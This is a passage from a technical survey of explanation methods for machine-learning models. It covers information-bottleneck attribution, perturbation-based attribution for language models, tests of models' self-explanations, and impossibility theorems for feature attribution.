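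On the digits, 16 graduate students rated from 0 to 5 how well the highlighted patches captured each digit's key characteristics. VIBI averaged 3.53, the gradient map 3.45, L2X 1.94 and LIME 1.37. These ratings are only weak evidence of what the network used.

### A test on the black box itself

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, ran a more direct test. They gave the black box itself, not VIBI's predictor, only the ten words that each method selected and checked whether its answer stayed the same. They also measured what share of the selected words two similar documents had in common. The results are averages over five training runs:

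| Data | Measure | VIBI | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | same answer | 56.8% | 84.8% | 79.0% |
| | shared words | 0.6% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech | same answer | 67.3% | 75.3% | 80.6% |
| | shared words | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| News topics | same answer | 66.6% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| | shared words | 1.7% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

VIBI ranked last of the three methods in every row. Removing the ten words it selected from a film review or news article left the black box's confidence almost unchanged. About 31% of the words it chose from reviews were stopwords or punctuation, compared with 13% for L2X. The penalty may have pulled the selection towards a fixed prior and away from the words that matter, but Vo and colleagues did not test this by varying β.

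Vo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, AIM, which kept the black box's answer for 93% to 99.6% of texts. They train AIM to match the black box's answers on masked texts, which gives it an advantage over VIBI in this test. That advantage can't explain why VIBI did worse than L2X, which also lacks this training. VIBI and L2X used architectures that matched AIM's, and Vo and colleagues tuned each method for its best score on the test. The texts with only ten words left are still off-distribution inputs, which weakens the result as evidence of attribution fidelity.

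They also counted clusters of repeated or related words in each explanation. VIBI's ten words from a film review formed 3.9 clusters, and L2X's formed 2.5. VIBI's explanations are therefore less repetitive, as Bang and colleagues hoped, though stopwords may account for some of the variety. But Vo and colleagues regard fewer clusters as better, because they think an explanation should include all the synonyms that support a prediction.

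Bang and colleagues didn't measure VIBI's stability in any sense. The closest evidence is the overlap between similar documents, which is a rough guide because two similar reviews can make the same point in different words. A trained VIBI selector, like a trained L2X selector, gives the same explanation on every run, but their experiments don't show whether a second selector trained on the same black box would agree with the first. The jumps in fidelity between settings give some reason to doubt that it would.

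### Noise inside the network

VIBI applies its penalty to the choice of features, whereas *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) penalizes the amount of information that a model uses about each feature. As this penalty falls, the model uses more information and predicts better, and the order in which it starts using features shows their importance. However, *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) classes such "distributed" bottlenecks among those that researchers build into a model during training. They therefore explain the new model and can't help to explain a decision by an existing one.

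Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, found a way to add a bottleneck to an image network that is already trained. Their method, IBA (information bottleneck attribution), replaces part of the signal in one layer with noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

R is a value that the layer computes for this image, and ε is random noise with the mean and variance that R has across many images. With λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise gets through. IBA looks for the values of λ that let through as little as possible while the network still recognizes the class:

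1. It starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so the network behaves almost normally.
2. It runs ten copies of the image through the network, each with different noise, and adds the classification error to β times the information that passes.
3. It adjusts every λ to reduce this total, and repeats the process ten times.
4. At each location in the layer, it adds up the information across channels and stretches the resulting map to the size of the image.

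IBA measures the information at each point by the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and the distribution of pure noise. For a value one standard deviation above its average, the divergence is 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5, and 0 at λ = 0. Most attribution methods produce scores with no unit, but IBA's scores are in bits, so they can show, for example, that a monkey's face supplied up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree beside it almost none.

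IBA takes 100 runs of the network per image, far fewer than the 8,000 queries RISE used for ResNet50. But it has to add noise to an internal layer and compute gradients back to that layer, so a customer with only API access to the model can't use it. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) describes IBA as applicable to any black-box model without its internal parameters, but IBA needs access to the layers even though it leaves the parameters unchanged.

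### How IBA performed

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with gradient methods, occlusion and Grad-CAM on two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test removes image tiles in order of importance, first from the top and then from the bottom, and measures the area between the two curves. Another counts how many of the highest-scoring pixels fall inside a box drawn around the object. Higher is better in both, and "best rival" is the highest score among the other methods:

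| Test | IBA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, removal of 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| ResNet-50, removal of 8×8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| ResNet-50, removal of 14×14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.577 |
| VGG-16, box | 0.593 | 0.441 |
| ResNet-50, box | 0.620 | 0.468 |

IBA has a clear lead only on the box test, which, like the pointing game, checks whether an explanation locates the object, not what the network used. Schulz and colleagues also tuned IBA's settings on the removal test but ran the other methods with the settings their designers suggested.

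A sanity check gave better evidence that the maps depend on the model. When the researchers replaced the weights in the network's last layer with random ones, IBA's maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, one of the gradient methods, stayed similar even with much of the network randomized, so they can't show what the network learned.

### What zero bits guarantee

IBA's estimate is an upper bound on the information that passes through the bottleneck, so if a region scores zero, the network doesn't need it to make the prediction. LIME and RISE don't guarantee this. However, Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use the region when there is no added noise.

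Under the loan rule, the way to keep the approval with the fewest bits for the applicant with all three facts is to pass income and either savings or the guarantor. If a bottleneck passes savings and replaces the guarantor with noise, the guarantor scores zero bits. But the savings were equally unnecessary, and another run could have reversed the two scores. A score of zero therefore means that a feature was not needed given what else got through, not that the model ignored it. Schulz and colleagues report the equivalent on photographs, where IBA may discard some of the objects when an image contains several of the same class.

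The guarantee has two further limits. First, it applies to locations in a layer, each of which summarizes a wider area of the image, so information about a pixel can pass through a neighbouring location. Second, IBA pushes the probability of the class up, usually to nearly 1, instead of reproducing the original output, so the network with noise is not quite the network being explained. If the network originally gave the class a probability of 60%, IBA explains how that probability could have been almost 100%.

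The number of bits also depends on the settings. With very large β, noise replaces all the signal and the map is blank. With smaller β, more bits pass for the same image and the same prediction. Bits can be compared across images and models only if β, the layer and the noise are comparable too, although Schulz and colleagues present them as an absolute scale.

### Text, video and captions

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, and Solopova and colleagues applied it to networks that detect faked videos. The video study gives some evidence about input stability, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. The highlighted regions overlapped by 76% to 83% from one frame to the next. However, the researchers compared maps from several layers and chose the layer with the clearest map. A map that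 always marked the centre of the face would also overlap heavily between frames.

Most recent criticism comes from work on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapted IBA to CLIP in a method called M2IB. There is no class label to preserve, so M2IB keeps the parts of the image that help to predict the caption's representation, and the parts of the caption that help to predict the image's.

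Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, raise three main objections to M2IB and IBA. The random noise means the optimizer can reach many different solutions, so repeated runs give different maps. Changing β can change the explanation entirely. KL divergence is never negative, so the map can't distinguish evidence for a match from evidence against it. In their example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog.

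Their replacement, NIB, scales all the features in a layer by a single number between 0 and 1 and shrinks the noise to zero. This removes the randomness and β, but also the bottleneck. Without noise, features at half strength carry as much information as features at full strength, because doubling them recovers the original values. The scores can therefore no longer be interpreted as bits, and the method comes closer to integrated gradients, which also scales its input between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues report average improvements over earlier methods of 9% for images and 59% for text.

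Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, tested both methods on images with annotated regions. Some captions matched the image and others had one of two kinds of flaw, which they call selective bias and perturbation bias. The scores are the overlap between highlighted and annotated regions, in per cent, averaged over five random seeds:

| Caption | M2IB (2023) | NIB (2025) | TIB (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
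| matching | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| selective bias | 11.8 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| perturbation bias | 8.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

NIB did worse than M2IB, the method it was supposed to improve, although it did better on several removal tests in the same paper. Its score for matching captions had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across seeds, compared with 2.2 for M2IB and 1.0 for TIB, so removing the noise did not make the results on this benchmark steadier. All the overlaps are low.

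A standard bottleneck puts equal weight on explaining every image-caption pair, so it highlights something even when the caption has nothing to do with the image. TIB trains an extra network to estimate how unreliable each pair is. When the estimate is high, TIB adds more noise and puts less weight on fitting the pair, so the map fades for badly mismatched pairs.

This is sensible if the user wants to know where the captioned object is, but riskier if the goal is to explain the model. If CLIP wrongly gives a mismatched caption a high score, something in the image caused that score, and a faithful explanation should show it. An explainer that highlights little when the caption is wrong could hide the errors a developer is looking for. Huang and colleagues measured overlap with the correct region, which can't reveal this problem.

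### Time series and off-distribution inputs

An input bottleneck like VIBI's has the same problem with off-distribution inputs as other removal methods. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this problem for time series, such as heartbeats, in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*. Their method, TimeX++, uses a generator network to turn the masked series into a complete and realistic one. Training rewards the mask if the classifier gives this new series the original label.

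The loss term meant to keep the explanation short has the same form as VIBI's penalty, the KL divergence between the probability of keeping each value and a fixed prior r. For attributions, Zheng and colleagues set r to 0.5 by default. The penalty is then 1 bit whether a value is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped, so the term discourages definite choices but doesn't favour short explanations. For counterfactuals they set r to 0.1, where keeping a value adds 3.3 bits and dropping it adds 0.15, so the term favours a small mask.

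TimeX++ did well on data where the relevant values are known. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method ranks the relevant values above the rest. On one artificial dataset, TimeX++ scored 0.85, its predecessor TimeX 0.71 and integrated gradients 0.58. On heartbeat data, they scored 0.66, 0.47 and 0.42 respectively.

On real data without known answers, the researchers masked the top 10% of values and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. The ranking of the methods depended on what replaced the masked values, as it does for images. On a dataset of human movements, TimeX++ caused the largest drop when the replacements were averages, and TimeX did when they were zeros.

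The generator also creates a new way for information to leak, because it receives the whole original series along with the mask and could encode hidden values in small changes to its output. A penalty keeps that output close to a reference in which random background replaces the hidden values, but a classifier can respond to very small changes. Training TimeX++ also requires gradients from the classifier, so unlike VIBI, it doesn't work with query access alone.

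## Language models explained from their inputs and outputs

Most people reach a large language model through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. They can hide parts of the prompt and see what changes, as LIME and SHAP do. This is hard because a prompt can run to thousands of words, the answer is text rather than a number, and the same prompt can produce different answers. A word's effect can also depend on the words around it. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, neither "never" nor "fails" is praise on its own, but together they are.

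### What to hide, and what to put in its place

A method can hide words, sentences or whole documents. Smaller units give more detail but require more queries. Hiding each word of a 10,000-word prompt once takes 10,000 queries. People with access to the model's internals can use fewer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each word with a number of model runs that depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt. Its guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly enough as words are gradually removed, and the method needs gradients, which an ordinary interface doesn't provide.

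The simplest way to hide a unit is to delete it. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions made from tables written out as text, deletes a label and its value together, as in "income: yes". Other methods insert a placeholder or a different plausible value. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model to fill the gaps with words that fit the sentence, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement.

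### Scoring a change in text

LIME and SHAP need a number for each altered input, so an explainer has to convert the model's text answer into a number. It can measure how similar the new answer is to the original. If the interface provides probabilities, the explainer can instead measure how likely the model is to produce the original answer given the altered prompt.

Suppose a lender gives a language model the loan rule as a fixed instruction, followed by four sentences: "Ana has an income. Ana has savings. Ana has a guarantor. Write formally." The model replies, "Dear Ana, your loan is approved." We delete one of the four sentences at a time. We measure the similarity between the original answer and the new one by dividing the number of words they share by the square root of the product of their lengths. For the probability measure, suppose deleting "Ana has an income" cuts the probability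 of "approved" from 99% to 1%, and deleting "Write formally" cuts the probability of "Dear" from 90% to 30%, while the other words stay as likely as before.

| Deleted sentence | New answer | Fall in similarity | Fall in log₂ probability, per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has an income. | Dear Ana, your loan is refused. | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Write formally. | Hi Ana, loan approved! | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ana has savings. | unchanged | 0 | 0 |
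| Ana has a guarantor. | unchanged | 0 | 0 |

Scoring by similarity ranks the style instruction first because deleting it changed more words. Scoring by probability ranks income first because, once the letter has opened with "Dear Ana", the rest of the original is just as likely without the style instruction. Both rankings are correct for the whole letter. Someone who wants to explain only the decision should score only the decision, for example by comparing the probabilities of "approved" and "refused". *TabSHAP* does this by measuring how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift.

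Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several scores on real models. One text-only score, BERTScore, uses another language model to match the words of two texts by meaning. Another, SUMM, uses a summarization model to estimate how likely the original answer would be given the new one. Rankings from these two had a correlation of 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on question answering, while rankings from log probability differed noticeably from both. The researchers recommend log probability where it is available, because its explanations performed best when they tested them with other scores. But an interface that lists only the few most likely next words may not be enough, since removing part of the input can make the original answer very unlikely.

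In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more respondents thought BERTScore's explanations were faithful than thought log probability's were. They judged by reading the text and the highlighted passages, so the result is evidence of how convincing the explanations look.

### MExGen: from sentences to phrases

MExGen, the method from the same paper, saves queries by starting with large units:

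1. It splits the text into sentences and estimates an attribution for each.
2. It splits the highest-scoring sentences, at most three for a summary, into phrases.
3. It estimates the attributions again for this mixture of sentences and phrases.

Its LIME-like version, C-LIME, uses ten altered prompts per unit and hides at most three units at once. A document of 20 sentences therefore takes 200 queries. Splitting three of the sentences into eight phrases each gives 41 units, which take another 410. At the same rate, attributing the answer to 400 separate words would take 4,000 queries.

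Hiding only a few units at a time keeps the altered text close to the original, but it can miss units that can substitute for each other. Suppose a 20-sentence application mentions savings near the start and a guarantor near the end. A random group of three sentences includes both only 1.6% of the time, so C-LIME will rarely test the application with both hidden. MExGen's version of SHAP, called L-SHAP, scores each sentence by hiding it alone or with others no more than two places away. It would never hide these two together, so under the loan rule it would give both a score of zero.

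To test fidelity, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed text, highest-ranked first, until 20% was gone. They then measured the area under the curve of the change in output, where a larger area indicates higher fidelity. PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP software library, gives the same score to all the words in a cluster. It had at least as many queries as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

| Task, model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
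|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News highlights, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News highlights, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME was best or joint best in four of the five rows. Hiding one unit at a time takes a tenth as many queries and scored close to C-LIME in three rows, but it was the worst method for Flan-UL2, the largest of the three models. Each row uses the same score to produce the explanation and to test it, which favours methods that remove text much as the test does.

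### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) needs only the text of a model's inputs and outputs. It leaves words out of the prompt and scores each new answer by its word overlap with the original answer, giving rare words more weight. A word's attribution is the average score for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that don't.

If the explainer tries every combination, the difference between the averages is the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value, despite the method's name. The Banzhaf value weights all combinations equally, whereas the Shapley formula gives more weight to very small and very large ones. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas. For the loan rule, with the original decision scored as 1 and the other as 0, the Banzhaf values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the same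 as LIME's coefficients with equal weights.

Using fewer combinations can distort the scores badly. TokenSHAP always includes the prompts that lack exactly one word and adds a random sample of the others. If it uses only the single removals for the loan rule, it gives income a score of 1 and savings and the guarantor −0.5 each, although neither counts against the applicant. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's test, random combinations improved on the single removals only when the sample reached about 40% of all combinations, which is about 410 queries for a ten-word prompt and 419,000 for a 20-word one.

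Another test of TokenSHAP checked whether it gave random words inserted into prompts less importance than the real words. The average gap was 0.033, compared with 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should have a gap near zero, so the test's error seems to be about as large as TokenSHAP's lead.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. This randomness adds noise to every query, on top of the noise from sampling combinations. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyzes how it affects Shapley values. The calculation uses the model's answer for each combination several times, with plus and minus signs that should cancel when the shares are added. If the explainer queries the model afresh each time, the answers may differ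 and not cancel, so the shares may not add up to the total.

Storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it makes the attributions add up again and reduces the number of queries for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But the explanation then depends on which answers happened to come first. If a model follows the loan rule in 90% of queries, all eight stored answers will be correct in only 43% of runs. In the rest, the attributions may be wrong even though they add up. Naudot and colleagues point out that querying each combination repeatedly reduces the noise. Storing and reusing the average of those answers also makes the attributions add up, but ten repeats require ten times as many queries.

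*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) handles variation in a model's answers by running a prompt 500 times and explaining the most frequent answer. This gives a stable target but leaves the less common answers unexplained.

Sampling combinations can make rankings unstable even when the model's output is fixed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reran sampled Shapley values for text classifiers with five random seeds and found low correlations between the rankings, especially for long texts. Using more queries made the rankings more stable. Rewording the prompt can also change the ranking. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested a method that discounts repeated information (also called RISE, but unrelated to the image method). Duplicated text had almost no effect on the method's scores, but paraphrasing could still reorder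 them. Some of this reordering may be justified, because a model can respond differently to different wording.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding words that act together

None of these methods reports which words act together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the model's score as a sum of terms for groups of words:

f(m) = Σ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k).

Here m lists the words that stay in the prompt, k lists the words in a group, ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of words on both lists, and F(k) is the size of the group's term. For the loan rule, the terms for groups of two and three facts account for the 0.27 of the variance that LIME's linear surrogate did not explain.

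These terms convert into the formula that exactly matched the rule in the HF-LIME example: +1 for income with savings, +1 for income with a guarantor, and −1 for all three together. The −1 stops an applicant with all three from being counted twice, so a reader can tell that savings and a guarantor are alternatives.

A long prompt has far too many possible groups to check one by one, so SPEX assumes that only a few matter and searches for them:

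1. It chooses masks in a pattern that adds the terms together in batches. If large terms are rare, most batches contain no more than one.
2. It repeats the pattern with certain words switched from hidden to shown, or the reverse. A term changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words, so the sequence of signs identifies the group. An error-correcting code determines which words to switch, so that a few noisy results don't spoil the answer.
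3. It subtracts the terms it has found and searches the batches again.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On 10,000 random masks per input, it reproduced the model's outputs up to about 20% better than methods that give each word a single score. They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two appearances of "trolley". Using SPEX, Kang and colleagues found that these two words, in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

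SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 words. ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same fidelity with about a tenth as many. It relies on a pattern in language models. When a group of words matters, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one of its words matter too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and reads the important groups from the trees. In the experiments, it used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries for n units, or 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units, and fitted the outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear model.

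These scores measure surrogate fidelity on prompts with about half their content missing, which rarely resemble anything a user would write. For generated answers, SPEX and ProxySPEX also scored the probability of the original text, so we can't tell from their results how well they would work with text alone. The explanations are long. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to match the full fit on reviews and image captions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the gain in fidelity but finds that researchers still struggle to interpret complex combinations of words.

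ProxySPEX also explains its trees rather than the model itself. ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, calculates the trees' interactions exactly and can then add an estimate of what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, including language tasks, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The correction becomes noisy as inputs grow, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. For groups of up to three among 100 sentences, the correction would need far more than 10,000 queries, so most users with long prompts will have to rely on the trees alone.

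### Answers from memory

A language model may answer from a passage in the prompt or from what it learned in training. If either is enough, removing the passage may leave the answer unchanged, and a query cannot remove what the model learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing passages could reveal which source supplied a claim. ContextCite, which fits a sparse linear surrogate to the results of random removals, scored an AUROC of 0.507 on one model with 64 removals per claim, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models.

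*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes from such cases that removal tests are unsuitable for language models, and adds that damaged text can make a model refuse to answer. Refusals are a serious problem. But if the answer stays the same when a passage is removed, the test still shows that the model didn't need the passage, which may be all the user wants to know.

Some methods need less computation because they don't repeatedly remove parts of the input, but they have more trouble distinguishing text that supports an answer from text the model used. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the documents behind a search answer. It has a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each document supports them, then calculates each document's share from the ratings. On one dataset, Kernel SHAP had to process at least 15 times as much text for similar quality. However,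 a document can get credit for supporting a claim that the model drew from its training instead. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on past prompts and responses to score which sentences belong together. The network can then explain an answer without further queries, but sentences can belong together without one having influenced the other.

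### Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest method is to ask the model for its reasons. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested such answers by removing facts from the model's input. They gave Claude, GPT and Gemini models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts, and asked them to choose the best of 13 financial advisors and name the three facts that had most influenced the choice. Four of the eight test conditions used GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning.

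For each fact, they measured how often the choice changed when they replaced that fact's value with a very different one, and how often the choice stayed the same when they marked the other 17 facts as unknown. The models' own rankings had an average correlation of 0.349 with the first measure and 0.354 with the second. On each measure, a fact the model hadn't named scored higher than one it had named in about 58% of responses.

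Chance probably accounts for some of those cases, because each score rests on three queries and the comparison sets the strongest of 15 unnamed facts against the weakest of three named ones. Still, the three named facts changed the choice 58% of the time on average, hardly more than the 56% for the three strongest unnamed facts. The explanations also varied when the query was repeated. When models could word the facts freely, 93% of the positions in the top three changed. Much of that was paraphrase, but 24% still changed when the models had to use fixed names.

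Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models gave numerical attributions but sometimes described them as "illustrative placeholders" when asked how they had produced them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found more favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They measured how much a model's explanations of its own behaviour help an observer predict what it will do on related inputs. Across 18 models, the observer's predictions improved by 11% to 37% on a normalized measure. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. But 5% to 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading.

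Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations directly with MExGen. They gave GPT-5 mini an explanation of one answer and asked it to predict how the same model would answer another question about the same passage. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions for three small open models:

| Explanation | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top sentence from MExGen | 10 to 17 |
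| Top word from MExGen | −1 to 1 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 |

The reasoning improved predictions the most, but mainly because it contained useful information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 points, so only about a quarter of the gain was specific to Llama.

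A self-explanation can also serve as a list of claims to test. Pawar and colleagues' procedure uses 18 queries to check the three facts that the explanation names, whereas C-LIME would use 180 to score all 18 facts. Those 18 queries can show whether any of the three had no effect. Finding an important fact that the model left out requires another 90 queries to test the other 15.

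## Proofs about what local explanations can tell

When an experiment shows that a particular explanation misleads, a better method or more computing power might fix the problem. Two groups of researchers have proved limits that neither would remove. These limits hold even if the explainer calculates everything exactly and nobody tries to deceive.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

People often use an attribution to predict the effect of a small change. They may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, or whether a model that reads X-rays reacts to a watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

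- The method is complete, which means that its attributions, like SHAP's, add up to the difference between the model's output and its average.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. The reference incomes range evenly from £0 to £100,000, and the applicant earns £50,000. Here are two possible models, with straight lines between the points:

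| Income | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £40,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| £50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £60,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| £100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each model's graph is tent-shaped, with its peak at £60,000 for the first model and £40,000 for the second. Both models average 0.3, so every complete method gives income the same attribution, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. But a pay rise of £5,000 would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

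We can also change the attribution without changing anything near the applicant. If we raise both ends of the first tent from 0 to 1 and leave the score between £40,000 and £60,000 unchanged, the average rises to 0.7 and the attribution becomes −0.2.

The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues start with any behaviour near the input and any attribution. They keep that behaviour inside the neighbourhood and attach straight pieces outside it, with slopes that produce the required average. Linearity lets them do this one feature at a time, and completeness then determines each feature's attribution.

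Someone who sees only the attribution has to treat the two tents alike. If they answer "a rise would help" with probability q, they are right with probability q about the first model and 1 − q about the second. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone guessing without the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity therefore can't both be high for every model in the class.

The theorem applies only if the class of models is rich enough to contain such shapes, as ordinary neural networks are, and the reference distribution has some values outside the neighbourhood. It assumes continuous features, so it doesn't apply to the loan rule's three yes/no facts. It also doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete, or plain gradients, which answer this kind of question correctly if the change is small enough. The no-free-lunch theorem shows only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood,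 whereas this theorem shows failure right around the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone couldn't establish this conclusion, though it may still be true.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what we learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the functions the model might be. The prediction rules out those that give the input a different output, and the explanation rules out those that would get a different explanation.

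For the loan rule we can count them. Three yes/no facts allow 256 different rules, of which 128 approve the applicant who has all three. These are the numbers left after three explanations:

| Explanation | Rules left |
|---|---|
| "Without an income, you would have been refused" | 64 |
| Occlusion scores of 1, 0 and 0 | 16 |
| Exact SHAP values of 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24 | 1 |

SHAP identifies the loan rule completely here, but to recover the rule, a reader would have to know the reference distribution and work through the candidate rules. An explanation can therefore contain much information that its reader never gets.

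Counting fails when features are continuous, because infinitely many functions remain. Günther and colleagues instead measure how flexible the remaining set is, using its Rademacher complexity:

1. Draw n random inputs and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1.
2. Find the function in the set that matches these random labels best. Its score is the average of output times label.
3. Repeat with new inputs and new tosses, and average the scores.

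If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels scores 1, and a set with only one function scores 0 because a fixed function matches coin tosses no better than chance. An explanation is informative if it lowers the complexity of the set.

Suppose a model has one feature, with values between −1 and 1. At the input 0, the model's output is 0, and the explanation is its gradient, which is also 0. We use a single random point x, so n = 1.

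Suppose the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. The best line reaches a height of |x| at the random point, which averages 1/2. Knowing the gradient then leaves only the flat line, so the complexity falls from 1/2 to 0. If the model could be any differentiable function, knowing the gradient doesn't reduce the complexity at all, because a function can be flat at 0, turn sharply, and still reach +1 or −1 before it gets to x.

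Between these extremes, suppose the slope is at most 1 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. A function that starts flat can then climb no higher than x²/2, which averages 1/6. The same calculation with other limits gives the rest of this table:

| What we know about the model | Before the gradient | After |
|---|---|---|
| straight line, slope at most 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| slope at most 1, changing by at most 1 per unit | 0.50 | 0.17 |
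| slope at most 1, changing by at most 10 per unit | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| slope at most 1, no limit on its changes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| any differentiable function | 1 | 1 |

The explanation is the same in every row, but how much we learn from it depends on what we already knew about the model. The third row counts as informative, though the gain is small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how much information a practical use requires.

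A more detailed explanation can make up for a lack of knowledge about the model. In the fourth row, for example, the complexity falls from 0.50 to 0.34 if the explanation also includes a certificate that the slope changes by at most 1 per unit within 0.2 of the input. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients with such a certificate are informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes.

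### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other methods follow the same pattern, with two exceptions:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with marginal removal | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | | trees of unlimited depth |
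| Any input with the other decision | trees of unlimited depth, differentiable functions | trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with the other decision | | trees of unlimited depth, differentiable functions |

The two exceptions guarantee the same decision across a whole region. A perfect anchor does so wherever its rule applies, and a nearest counterfactual does so for every input closer to the original than the counterfactual is. Practical software rarely provides either guarantee because it relies on sampling and incomplete searches.

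The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's outputs far from the input. The proof uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. With continuous features, a random input almost never shares a value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put each point of a random sample in its own tiny box and give it any label. It can then adjust its output in some other region to restore the average, so the SHAP values don't change. A shallow tree doesn't have enough branches for this.

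The same holds for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature. For these models, SHAP recovers the exact difference between each feature's contribution and its average contribution, which is the best an attribution can do. The explanation is still uninformative, because it doesn't constrain the model's predictions for a sample of other people.

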